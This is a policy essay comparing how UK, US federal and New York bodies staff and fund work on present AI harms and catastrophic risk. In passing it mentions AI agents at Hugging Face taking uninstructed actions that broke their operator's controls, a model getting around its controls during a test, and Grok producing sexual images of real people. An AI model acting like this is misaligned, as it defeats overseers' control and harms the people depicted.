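The ICO received roughly 40,000 data protection complaints a year in the mid-2020s, and Mills & Reeve, a law firm, says demand has been rising year on year. The UK kept the EU's complaint rules after Brexit, so the ICO too must investigate each complaint "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant about its progress and outcome. Someone who hears nothing for three months can ask a tribunal to order the ICO to act.

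The phrase "to the extent appropriate" gives the ICO wide discretion over how far to investigate a complaint. Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, complained to the ICO that a payments company had refused to give him all the data it held on him. The ICO read the correspondence, decided that the company had probably complied and closed the case. Delo sued, and the Court of Appeal held in 2023 that the ICO must consider every complaint but can decide how far to investigate it, and does not have to settle who was right.

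Even the lightest treatment of a complaint takes staff time. Suppose a complaint takes half an hour to read, assess and record, and half a day to investigate. The first step for 40,000 complaints would take 20,000 hours, a year's work for about twelve people. Investigating all of them would take about ninety more people. Managers can reduce the ninety by choosing which complaints to pursue, but they have to commit the twelve before they can compare any complaint with other uses of those people's time. If complaints rise by half, the first step takes eighteen people, regardless of other demands that year.

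The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, gave the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) a new principal objective and a list of matters it must consider, including innovation, according to the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025). Since 19 June 2026, the Act has also required organisations to take complaints themselves, acknowledge each one within 30 days and respond without undue delay. People who are still unhappy can go to the ICO.

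The ICO then published a framework on 4 February 2026 that set criteria for sorting complaints and warned that it may not always investigate, according to A&O Shearman's *The ICO publishes its regulatory approach* (2026). Boguslawski and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based triage for data protection complaints*, report that case officers now have more discretion to archive lower-risk cases and are to concentrate on those that involve large numbers of people, children, serious harm or wider compliance problems. Every complaint is still recorded and given an initial assessment. Investigating a quarter of the 40,000 complaints would take about 35 people, including the twelve, compared with just over a hundred to investigate them all.

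The total may not fall. In its response to a public consultation, the ICO suggested that more complaints might now end without its involvement, because organisations have to improve their own handling. But it also expects a significant increase in escalated complaints, according to Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework*. Both could happen, because more people will complain to a company if it has to answer, and some of those who dislike the answer will write to the regulator.

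The ICO also plans to use the volume and trends of complaints it doesn't investigate to decide when to intervene, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK ICO explains the Data (Use and Access) Act's new data protection* (2026). This is sensible for harms that people notice. Fifty complaints about one lender in a month are good evidence that something is wrong there, even if each is minor. But a biased hiring tool might produce only one complaint, from an applicant with a vague suspicion. The case officer would see one person, no children and no obvious serious harm, and under the new criteria could easily archive the complaint unless they guessed that thousands of others had the same experience.

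Someone whose data a company has leaked can complain to a regulator, but the people who would die in a future catastrophe, such as an attack on a power grid, can't, because nothing has happened to them yet and they don't know who they are. The framework's criteria would give such a case top priority because it involves very serious harm to many people, but regulators can only rank the cases they receive. The closest substitutes for a complainant are the company itself and employees who see a danger inside it. *Guardrails for growth* lists weak protection for whistleblowers and the lack of compulsory incident reports among its ten gaps, so UK regulators can't depend on hearing from either. The institute's tests are the main way the state finds out about these dangers, and the institute needs the company's permission to run them.

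### The Grok investigations

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly, which made the harm unusually easy to measure. The research group AI Forensics studied it by collecting 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Some of the images appeared to show children.

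The regulators moved quickly.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 January | The ICO contacted X and xAI |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X |
| 15 January | Ofcom noted X's announcement of measures to stop the Grok account making intimate images |
| 3 February | The ICO opened formal investigations into X and xAI |
| 6 February | Creating or requesting such images became unlawful |
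| 14 October | Ofcom published an update on its investigation |

RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026) gives the first of these dates, and SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) gives the one for the new offence. Ofcom and the ICO were looking at the same pictures under different laws, and a company could break one without breaking the other. Ofcom wanted to know whether X had protected its users from illegal content, and children from pornography. The ICO (2026) was concerned with the personal data behind the images, since a photograph of an identifiable woman is data about her.

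The Independent's *UK investigation launched into X over Grok AI's sexual images* reported that Ofcom could investigate X but not xAI over the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act did not cover every kind of chatbot. A user could make the same picture in the app, but of the two regulators, only the ICO could ask xAI about it. Ministers have since taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules.

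X announced its changes within three days of Ofcom opening the case. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. That threat may have pushed X to act, as may public anger and threats from ministers. Most of the harm averted on X itself was probably averted in those first weeks. The investigation then moved more slowly, because Ofcom has to send information requests and consider the answers. If it finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before it reaches a final one. Ofcom was still publishing updates in mid-October, nine months after it began. A fine could still deter other companies.

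In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety suggests one way to shorten enforcement (Griffiths, 2026). Ofcom must now go to court to have a service blocked or cut off from its income, and even an interim order takes nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths proposed that Ofcom might be allowed to order a company to act at once in urgent cases, with safeguards. Ofcom would then do the most useful part of the work early and could assign fewer people to the rest.

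Besides Grok, the same October update covered X's first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terrorist content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom still had serious concerns, although X had become faster at dealing with reports. The online safety team has thousands of other services to watch, and a case that ministers follow closely is hard to drop. Narayan boasted in his October speech of having stood up to "the richest man in the world". In this case, the political risk that Black and Baldwin describe directed attention to a real and serious harm. Action against a hiring tool that quietly rejected qualified women would have brought him no such political credit.

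### Specialisation and the money

There are good reasons to keep the institute out of work on present harms. People who can tell whether a model would help to build a weapon are scarce and expensive, and would be wasted on the ICO's correspondence. As in the EU, separation also protects their work from being crowded out, because the institute receives none of the 40,000 complaints and doesn't have to assign staff to them. The institute needs the trust of AI companies and the intelligence services, and it might lose some of it if its staff also collected evidence for fines. The ICO, Ofcom and the EHRC already have legal powers over present harms, so another body working on bias would mostly duplicate them.

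Critics object that the government separated the two kinds of work and funded only one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights observed that ministers had concentrated on economic growth and had taken important steps to reduce risk, "especially around national security". The Tony Blair Institute, which is generally keen on AI, also concluded that many regulators lack money and technical expertise, and that bias, privacy and misinformation get too little attention as a result. Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the science committee had the same worry in 2024, when their chair, Greg Clark, contrasted the regulators' resources with those of the big developers.

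The most recent budget figures largely bear this out for equality. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced four sums for AI security:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a new laboratory
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for cyber defences that use AI

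They come to £415 million, and none of it is for the ICO, Ofcom or the EHRC. The institute's extra £120 million equals about seven years of the EHRC's core budget, which has to cover every kind of discrimination. The Treasury did not say how many years the extra money covers. Spread over four years, it would raise the institute's funding from £66 million a year to £96 million. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, through which Kyle said the government was dealing with bias, began with about £400,000.

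The objection is weaker for the other two regulators, the ICO and Ofcom. The ICO gets most of its income from fees on organisations that handle personal data, and Ofcom from charges on the industries it oversees, so a Treasury announcement would not show most of their funding. The government raised the ICO's fees by about 30% in February 2025, the month Kyle renamed the institute. Parliament also gave Ofcom a large new online safety operation, paid for by industry. The EHRC has no such source and depends on a government grant. Some of the security money will also help with present harms, because the £130 million for cyber defence and infrastructure should stop ordinary criminals as well as catastrophic attacks.

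The EHRC's much smaller budget doesn't prove that it should get the next pound. The institute does work that no other British body could take over, and its tests will have been worth the money if they prevent even one mass-casualty attack. But it can only pass its findings to companies and ministers, who may not act on them, whereas the EHRC can already open an investigation or back a claimant and mainly lacks people and technical skill. An extra £5 million a year would raise the EHRC's budget by almost a third and cost £20 million over four years, a sixth of the institute's increase. Specialisation is a reason to give this money to the EHRC rather than the institute, but it doesn't justify withholding it from both.

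## US federal agencies since 2025

The United States has no federal AI regulator. As in the UK, a specialist body tests the most capable models but has no power over the companies that make them, and older agencies apply general laws on fraud and discrimination to AI. The American testing body is much smaller than the British one, and since 2025 President Trump has told several older agencies to drop some kinds of cases.

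### Three names for one testing centre

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards and has no enforcement powers. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* says the institute's original mandate was to work with more than 200 outside partners to develop scientific benchmarks for risk, promote best practice and guide responsible innovation. That mandate was broad enough to cover both present and future harms. In July 2024 NIST published a list of twelve risks from generative AI, including bias, privacy and false information as well as help with chemical and biological weapons.

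In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security". NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists the narrower mandate he gave it. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also examines rival countries' models for backdoors and foreign influence, serves as industry's main contact in government, and defends American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The mandate no longer covers bias and privacy. A month after the renaming, the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from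 its general AI risk management framework.

Much of the centre's work is commercial rather than directed at catastrophic risk. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only the last two are about security, and neither refers to mass casualties.

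The centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated that November, describes the same change at the agency. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The centre's mandate did not change either.

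### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. If each employee costs $250,000 in salary, benefits and overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing, so the centre probably has fewer. It had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. Even 40 people would be only eight per company, and the centre also has to examine Chinese models and draft standards.

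The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him while he was still completing his entry paperwork (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that Burns had lasted four days and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

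The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the department's confirmation on 20 July. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). In November the centre still had no permanent leader. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, whose scientists work on everything from atomic clocks to building fires, so the centre gets only part of his time. The worst of these leadership gaps came in July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in.

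### The pause in publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced AI models, mainly about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It called for the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to run a classified process for measuring that ability. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that the NSA decides which models are advanced enough to qualify, and that their developers can voluntarily submit them for review before release. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) adds that agencies must strengthen the government's own networks at the same time.

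A week later, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. Testing was to continue in private. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising The Wall Street Journal, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. They worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, which would be a poor use of very scarce staff. The government may still gain from the overlap if the NSA can run tests on classified systems that the centre couldn't.

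Secrecy has a justification here, because a report that one model is unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems would show attackers which model to use. But officials can withhold that detail and still publish an overall finding. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, because outside researchers and companies build on its results. He also pointed out that its reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

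The pause was never complete, as the centre still assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the pause became public. In July it and the UK institute published a joint test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In October the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices (NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, 2026) for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's controls, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The ninth is a recommendation to notify the government, whereas European providers of high-risk models have a legal duty to report serious incidents.

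Khanna wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although publishing them was part of the AI Action Plan. His complaint was narrower than the headlines about a halt. If he is right, the centre kept publishing about cyberattacks but gave up one of its last pieces of work on disinformation.

The new testing arrangements are also hard for outsiders to examine. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give key documents about them to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September.

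### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that in autumn 2026 the administration asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think the centre would gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being near the president.

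Britain's experience partly supports the second view. The UK institute is also part of a government department, a prime minister launched it, and it has eight times the money. But it still publishes its research and has not had three directors in a year and a half. The June pause is stronger evidence for the critics, because Cairncross and his colleagues could already stop the reports when the centre answered to the Commerce Department alone. An informal reporting line makes such an instruction easier to give and harder for Congress to trace. The $10 million figure dates from after the new arrangement began, so any funding increase has yet to come.

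### The Federal Trade Commission

Most federal work on near-term AI harm falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Some of its AI cases concern products that hurt people. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Other cases concern companies that lie about what their AI can do. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

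Cases about false claims continued after Trump took office. In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which said its software could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The commission put the true figure at 53%, about the same as chance. Such cases need few staff because an investigator only has to compare an advertised claim with test results.

The FTC retreated where the theory of harm was broader. One of the five cases from 2024 was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed product reviews for people who had never bought the product. The AI Action Plan called for a review of past FTC orders that might burden AI innovation, and in December 2025 the commission cancelled its order against Rytr.

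In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or romantic partner. Parents had by then sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in their chatbots. The commission asked how the companies test for harm to minors, design the characters and make money from the time users spend with them. It used its power to compel answers for a study without first suspecting anyone of breaking the law. This proactive supervision can uncover harms that lonely teenagers are unlikely to report.

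The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, gave the FTC more to do. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can penalise those that don't. Victims send their requests to the platforms, whose staff sort them first, so the FTC can save its investigators for firms that ignore requests.

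FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the agency had begun the fiscal year with about 1,315 staff and would shrink to about 1,100, a cut of 16%. Besides AI harms, those staff handle mergers and every other kind of consumer fraud.

### The end of disparate-impact cases

Federal work on bias declined the most. American discrimination law recognises two kinds of claim. In a disparate-treatment case, an employer treats people differently on purpose. In a disparate-impact case, a rule that looks neutral shuts out one group more than another without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. Under federal guidelines from 1978, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. The hiring tool in the earlier example passes 40 women for every 60 men, a ratio of two-thirds, so it would fail that test.

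In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination, had removed its AI guidance from its website in January. By the end of September it was closing its remaining disparate-impact complaints. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

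The EEOC can still pursue deliberate discrimination by software, but it has given up cases of unintentional discrimination, which AI makes more common. In 2023 it settled for $365,000 with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose program automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant found out by submitting the same application twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only as the younger person. The EEOC could still bring that case under the new policy because someone had written the age limits into the program. Modern hiring tools seldom contain such explicit rules. They learn patterns from past hiring, and those patterns can disadvantage women without anyone intending it.

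Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so the order can't abolish it. The order relies instead on agencies' freedom not to enforce a law, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Heckler v. Chaney*. Workers can still sue for themselves. In 2025, a federal judge in California let older applicants join together in *Mobley v. Workday* to argue that Workday's screening software discriminates by age. A lawsuit can force a company to produce the records a rejected applicant needs most. The EEOC could have asked for those records itself, but an applicant first has to suspect the software, find a lawyer and wait for years.

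In November 2026 the Justice Department formed an AI task force. It will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and be its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Misuse includes fraud and fake intimate images as well as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, so the task force could address both near-term and catastrophic harms. But coordination alone adds no investigators, and a focus on misuse suits cases against criminals better than cases against employers whose software is unintentionally biased.

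### Whether attention moved or fell

The testing centre did not grow as the civil rights work shrank, which is evidence against the idea that the government moved its attention from near-term harm to catastrophic risk. The centre has $10 million a year, its directors keep leaving, and the EEOC's lawyers could not have tested models for it. Trump's order on disparate impact also came a year before his officials became alarmed about Mythos, and it covered every kind of discrimination, most of which has nothing to do with AI. His administration would very likely have dropped its disparate impact cases even if frontier models had never existed.

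The case that concern about catastrophic harms displaced concern about near-term ones is stronger at NIST, where the same officials removed bias and misinformation from the agency's AI work and kept security. But promoting American industry was at least as large a part of the new agenda as preventing disasters.

Since 2025, federal agencies have put more effort into fake intimate images and children's use of chatbots, work that politicians of both parties support, and less into disinformation. In February 2025 CISA suspended employees who had worked on false claims about elections, and over that year it lost about a third of its staff. The loss also weakened work on catastrophic harms, because CISA protects power grids and water systems and the June 2026 order then gave it a share of the new testing.

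Senior officials clearly spend more time on frontier models than they did in 2025. In June 2026 they also barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic. It is harder to count the staff involved, because much of the work now belongs to the NSA, whose budget is secret. The government may therefore have more people working on catastrophic cyber risk than you would guess from the centre's $10 million. Hardly any of that work would help with a model that assists in making a pathogen, which is outside the NSA's usual expertise.

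### Who checks the auditors?

The administration's main response to the summer's incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

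The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards exist. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Measuring uplift is the obvious way to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Comments close on 22 February 2027, three weeks after the standards fall due, so the first auditors may have to choose their own methods before the guidance is final.

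Private audits appeal to a government short of specialists because companies pay for the auditors and can offer salaries that no agency could match. But an auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. American accounting shows how much checking such auditors need. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. In its 2024 inspections, it found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits it reviewed. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but these were experienced firms working to decades-old standards.

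Checking six AI companies would cost far less. If each company releases four major models a year, one person could handle all 24 audits, spending two weeks reading and querying each report. Suppose the government also repeats the tests in a quarter of the audits, and each repeat takes four people two months. The six repeats would require four more people. At $250,000 each, the five specialists would cost $1.25 million, an eighth of the centre's budget. Repeating the tests in every audit would raise the total to seventeen people.

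Those five specialists are a small number, but they would have to come from the same few people who test models before release and examine Chinese ones. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary published a month after the accord, argues that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's own expertise. The specialists would also need access to audits. The centre's mandate allows it to make voluntary agreements with outside evaluators as well as developers, so it could ask to see an audit but could not require it. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

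## New York's separate offices for hiring bias and catastrophic risk

When the EEOC closed its remaining disparate-impact complaints in September 2025, New York City still had its own law on biased hiring tools. Local Law 144 requires employers to commission and publish audits of the software. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law in the world to require such audits for commercial products. New York State has since passed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, and set up an office called DIGIT to administer it. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a team that will deal with both present harms and catastrophic risk.

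| Office | Answers to | AI harms it covers | Main sources of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | The mayor | Biased hiring tools, unfair pricing | Complaints |
| DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | The governor | Catastrophic risk | Developers' own reports |
| The attorney general's AI unit | The attorney general, whom voters elect separately | Scams, privacy, unsafe chatbots, intimate images, breaches of the RAISE Act | Consumers, whistleblowers, other bureaus |

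No official is in charge of all three offices, so, as in the EU, nobody can move spare staff between them.

### What employers must do under Local Law 144

The city passed Local Law 144 in late 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers software that screens people for jobs or promotions, but only if the software has a large say in the decision. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule a human. An employer with such a tool has three duties:

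- hire an independent auditor every year to measure the tool's bias
- publish a summary of the results on its website
- notify candidates in advance that it will use the tool

The auditor calculates the share of each sex, race and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate to get an "impact ratio". For women, the hiring tool in the earlier example has an impact ratio of 0.67. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish that figure, but not to stop using the tool. Other laws ban the discrimination itself, and a different body, the City Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's ban.

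The audits therefore prevent bias only indirectly. An employer might replace a tool to avoid publishing an embarrassing ratio, or a rejected applicant's lawyer might use the ratio in court. Both depend on employers publishing their audits, and few seem to. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a paper on hiring at a public employment agency, cites research that found audit reports from only about twenty of 391 employers (5%). Of the audits they posted, 96% showed impact ratios above 0.80, the four-fifths threshold in the federal guidelines.

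The missing 95% are hard to interpret. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, but it may also have no automated tool, or have decided that its recruiters give other things more weight than the tool's output. The high ratios among employers that did publish aren't very reassuring, because an employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it.

### Two complaints in two years

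In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The department received two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). It also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Nobody has ruled on those, and some companies may account for more than one.

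The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department hardly used the city's technology office, which could have advised on such questions. Researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found that the 32 companies had published audits. The department's review therefore covered only employers that had at least tried to comply and could not reveal anything about those that had posted nothing.

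Misrouted calls partly explain why there were only two complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place, and one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. If real calls were misrouted at the same rate, the two complaints that arrived would represent about eight, which is still very few in a city with millions of workers.

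Most applicants probably never had anything they could report. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page lists three grounds for complaint: an employer used a tool without an audit, didn't post the results, or didn't give notice. Applicants normally learn about the tool from the notice, so without one they have no reason to think anything is missing. An applicant who found no audit on the company's website couldn't tell whether the company had broken the law or had no tool. The page doesn't list bias itself, which an applicant couldn't detect from her own rejection anyway.

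People inside AI companies are much better placed to complain than job applicants are. In September 2026 the attorney general's office asked them to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous tips, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Anonymity matters because an engineer who reports her employer has more to lose than a job applicant who complains.

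### Why the department waited for complaints

The department had not asked for this work, and its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She said it had taken an "education-first approach" and had not received a significant number of complaints. After the Comptroller's report, the department again cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix how it takes complaints and to ask the technology office for help, but declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

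The department was in a weak position to say that non-compliance was rare, because it had decided not to look for it. Researchers had already checked 391 employers, and one official spending fifteen minutes on each employer's website could repeat the exercise in under three weeks. Finding out which of the employers that disclosed nothing used a covered tool would take far longer, because someone would have to write to them and question their answers.

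Employers have little reason to worry about the penalty. The maximum is $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts a year could cost nearly $550,000. But an employer with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being caught would face an expected penalty of about $5,500, which may be less than the price of an audit. Complying could also invite a lawsuit if the published ratio is poor.

The department had some reason to be cautious. Spending months pursuing missing web pages would have taken staff from cases of unpaid wages or consumer fraud, where it can get people their money back, and a published ratio may not change anyone's chance of a job. But the second point is an objection to the law itself, and the department could have tested it by finding out whether employers who published their results went on to change their tools.

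Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded the department's staff and funding after he took office in 2026. His commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations, and that algorithmic decisions were an early focus. The law firm also lists personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel among Levine's priorities. Shoppers notice and complain about hidden fees, so the new investigators will have to divide their time between hiring tools and more visible problems.

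A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department. The office would have an online complaint portal, publicise people's rights and be able to recommend enforcement. A better portal would help applicants who already suspect a problem. The Research and Analytics Division could do more for other applicants if Levine has it search for employers that should have published an audit.

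### DIGIT and the RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. The original text applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, puts the heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

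Hochul's administration put the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. DIGIT stands for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Large developers must do the following:

1. Register with DIGIT by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect, through a portal that opened on 10 November.
2. Publish a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.
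3. Send DIGIT an assessment of catastrophic risk every quarter.
4. Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
5. Pay charges that fund the state's oversight.

The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The public will also be able to report them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. DIGIT will publish annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the Act.

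DIGIT got its first full-time employee a little over three months before the law was due to take effect. Hochul announced on 21 September 2026 that Marc Gilman would be its deputy director, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Gilman, a technology lawyer, had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His background suits the job as the Act defines it, because most of DIGIT's work is to collect documents and check that they are complete and on time. To judge whether a developer's risk assessment is sound, he will need colleagues who understand how to test models. Without them, DIGIT could miss most of the problems in what it reads, as the city department did with 32 audits.

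The number of documents should be manageable. If ten developers register, they would send in forty quarterly assessments a year, which one specialist could read at a rate of one a week. Gilman knows which companies to expect, whereas the city department has to find out which employers use a hiring tool before it can ask them for an audit.

DIGIT also has a dependable source of money in the fees it charges developers. If it cost $5 million a year and ten developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $500,000, a thousandth of the revenue of the smallest firm in the group. The Department of Financial Services already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. As with Ofcom, charging industry protects the office from cuts elsewhere in the government's budget, but none of the money is available for hiring bias. Local Law 144 gave the city department no comparable income, although legislators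 could have charged the companies that sell hiring software.

### Who receives the incident reports

In California, developers instead report safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also plans for earthquakes and wildfires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) contrasts California's usual 15-day deadline with New York's 72 hours. California's 24-hour deadline for the most urgent cases suits an emergency office better, because the office can warn hospitals or send help.

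Most incidents will probably be less dramatic, such as a model that gets around its controls during a test and harms nobody. Someone then has to ask the company what went wrong and whether it has fixed the problem, as financial regulators routinely do. Since 2017, New York's banks and insurers have had to report cyberattacks to the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, so its staff are used to following up such reports. Emergency planners don't supervise companies, so they would have to learn this work while also preparing for disasters such as wildfires.

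A developer that operates in both states may have to report the same incident twice. DIGIT can reduce some of the duplication because it may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. But so far the federal government offers only voluntary practices.

### The attorney general's unit

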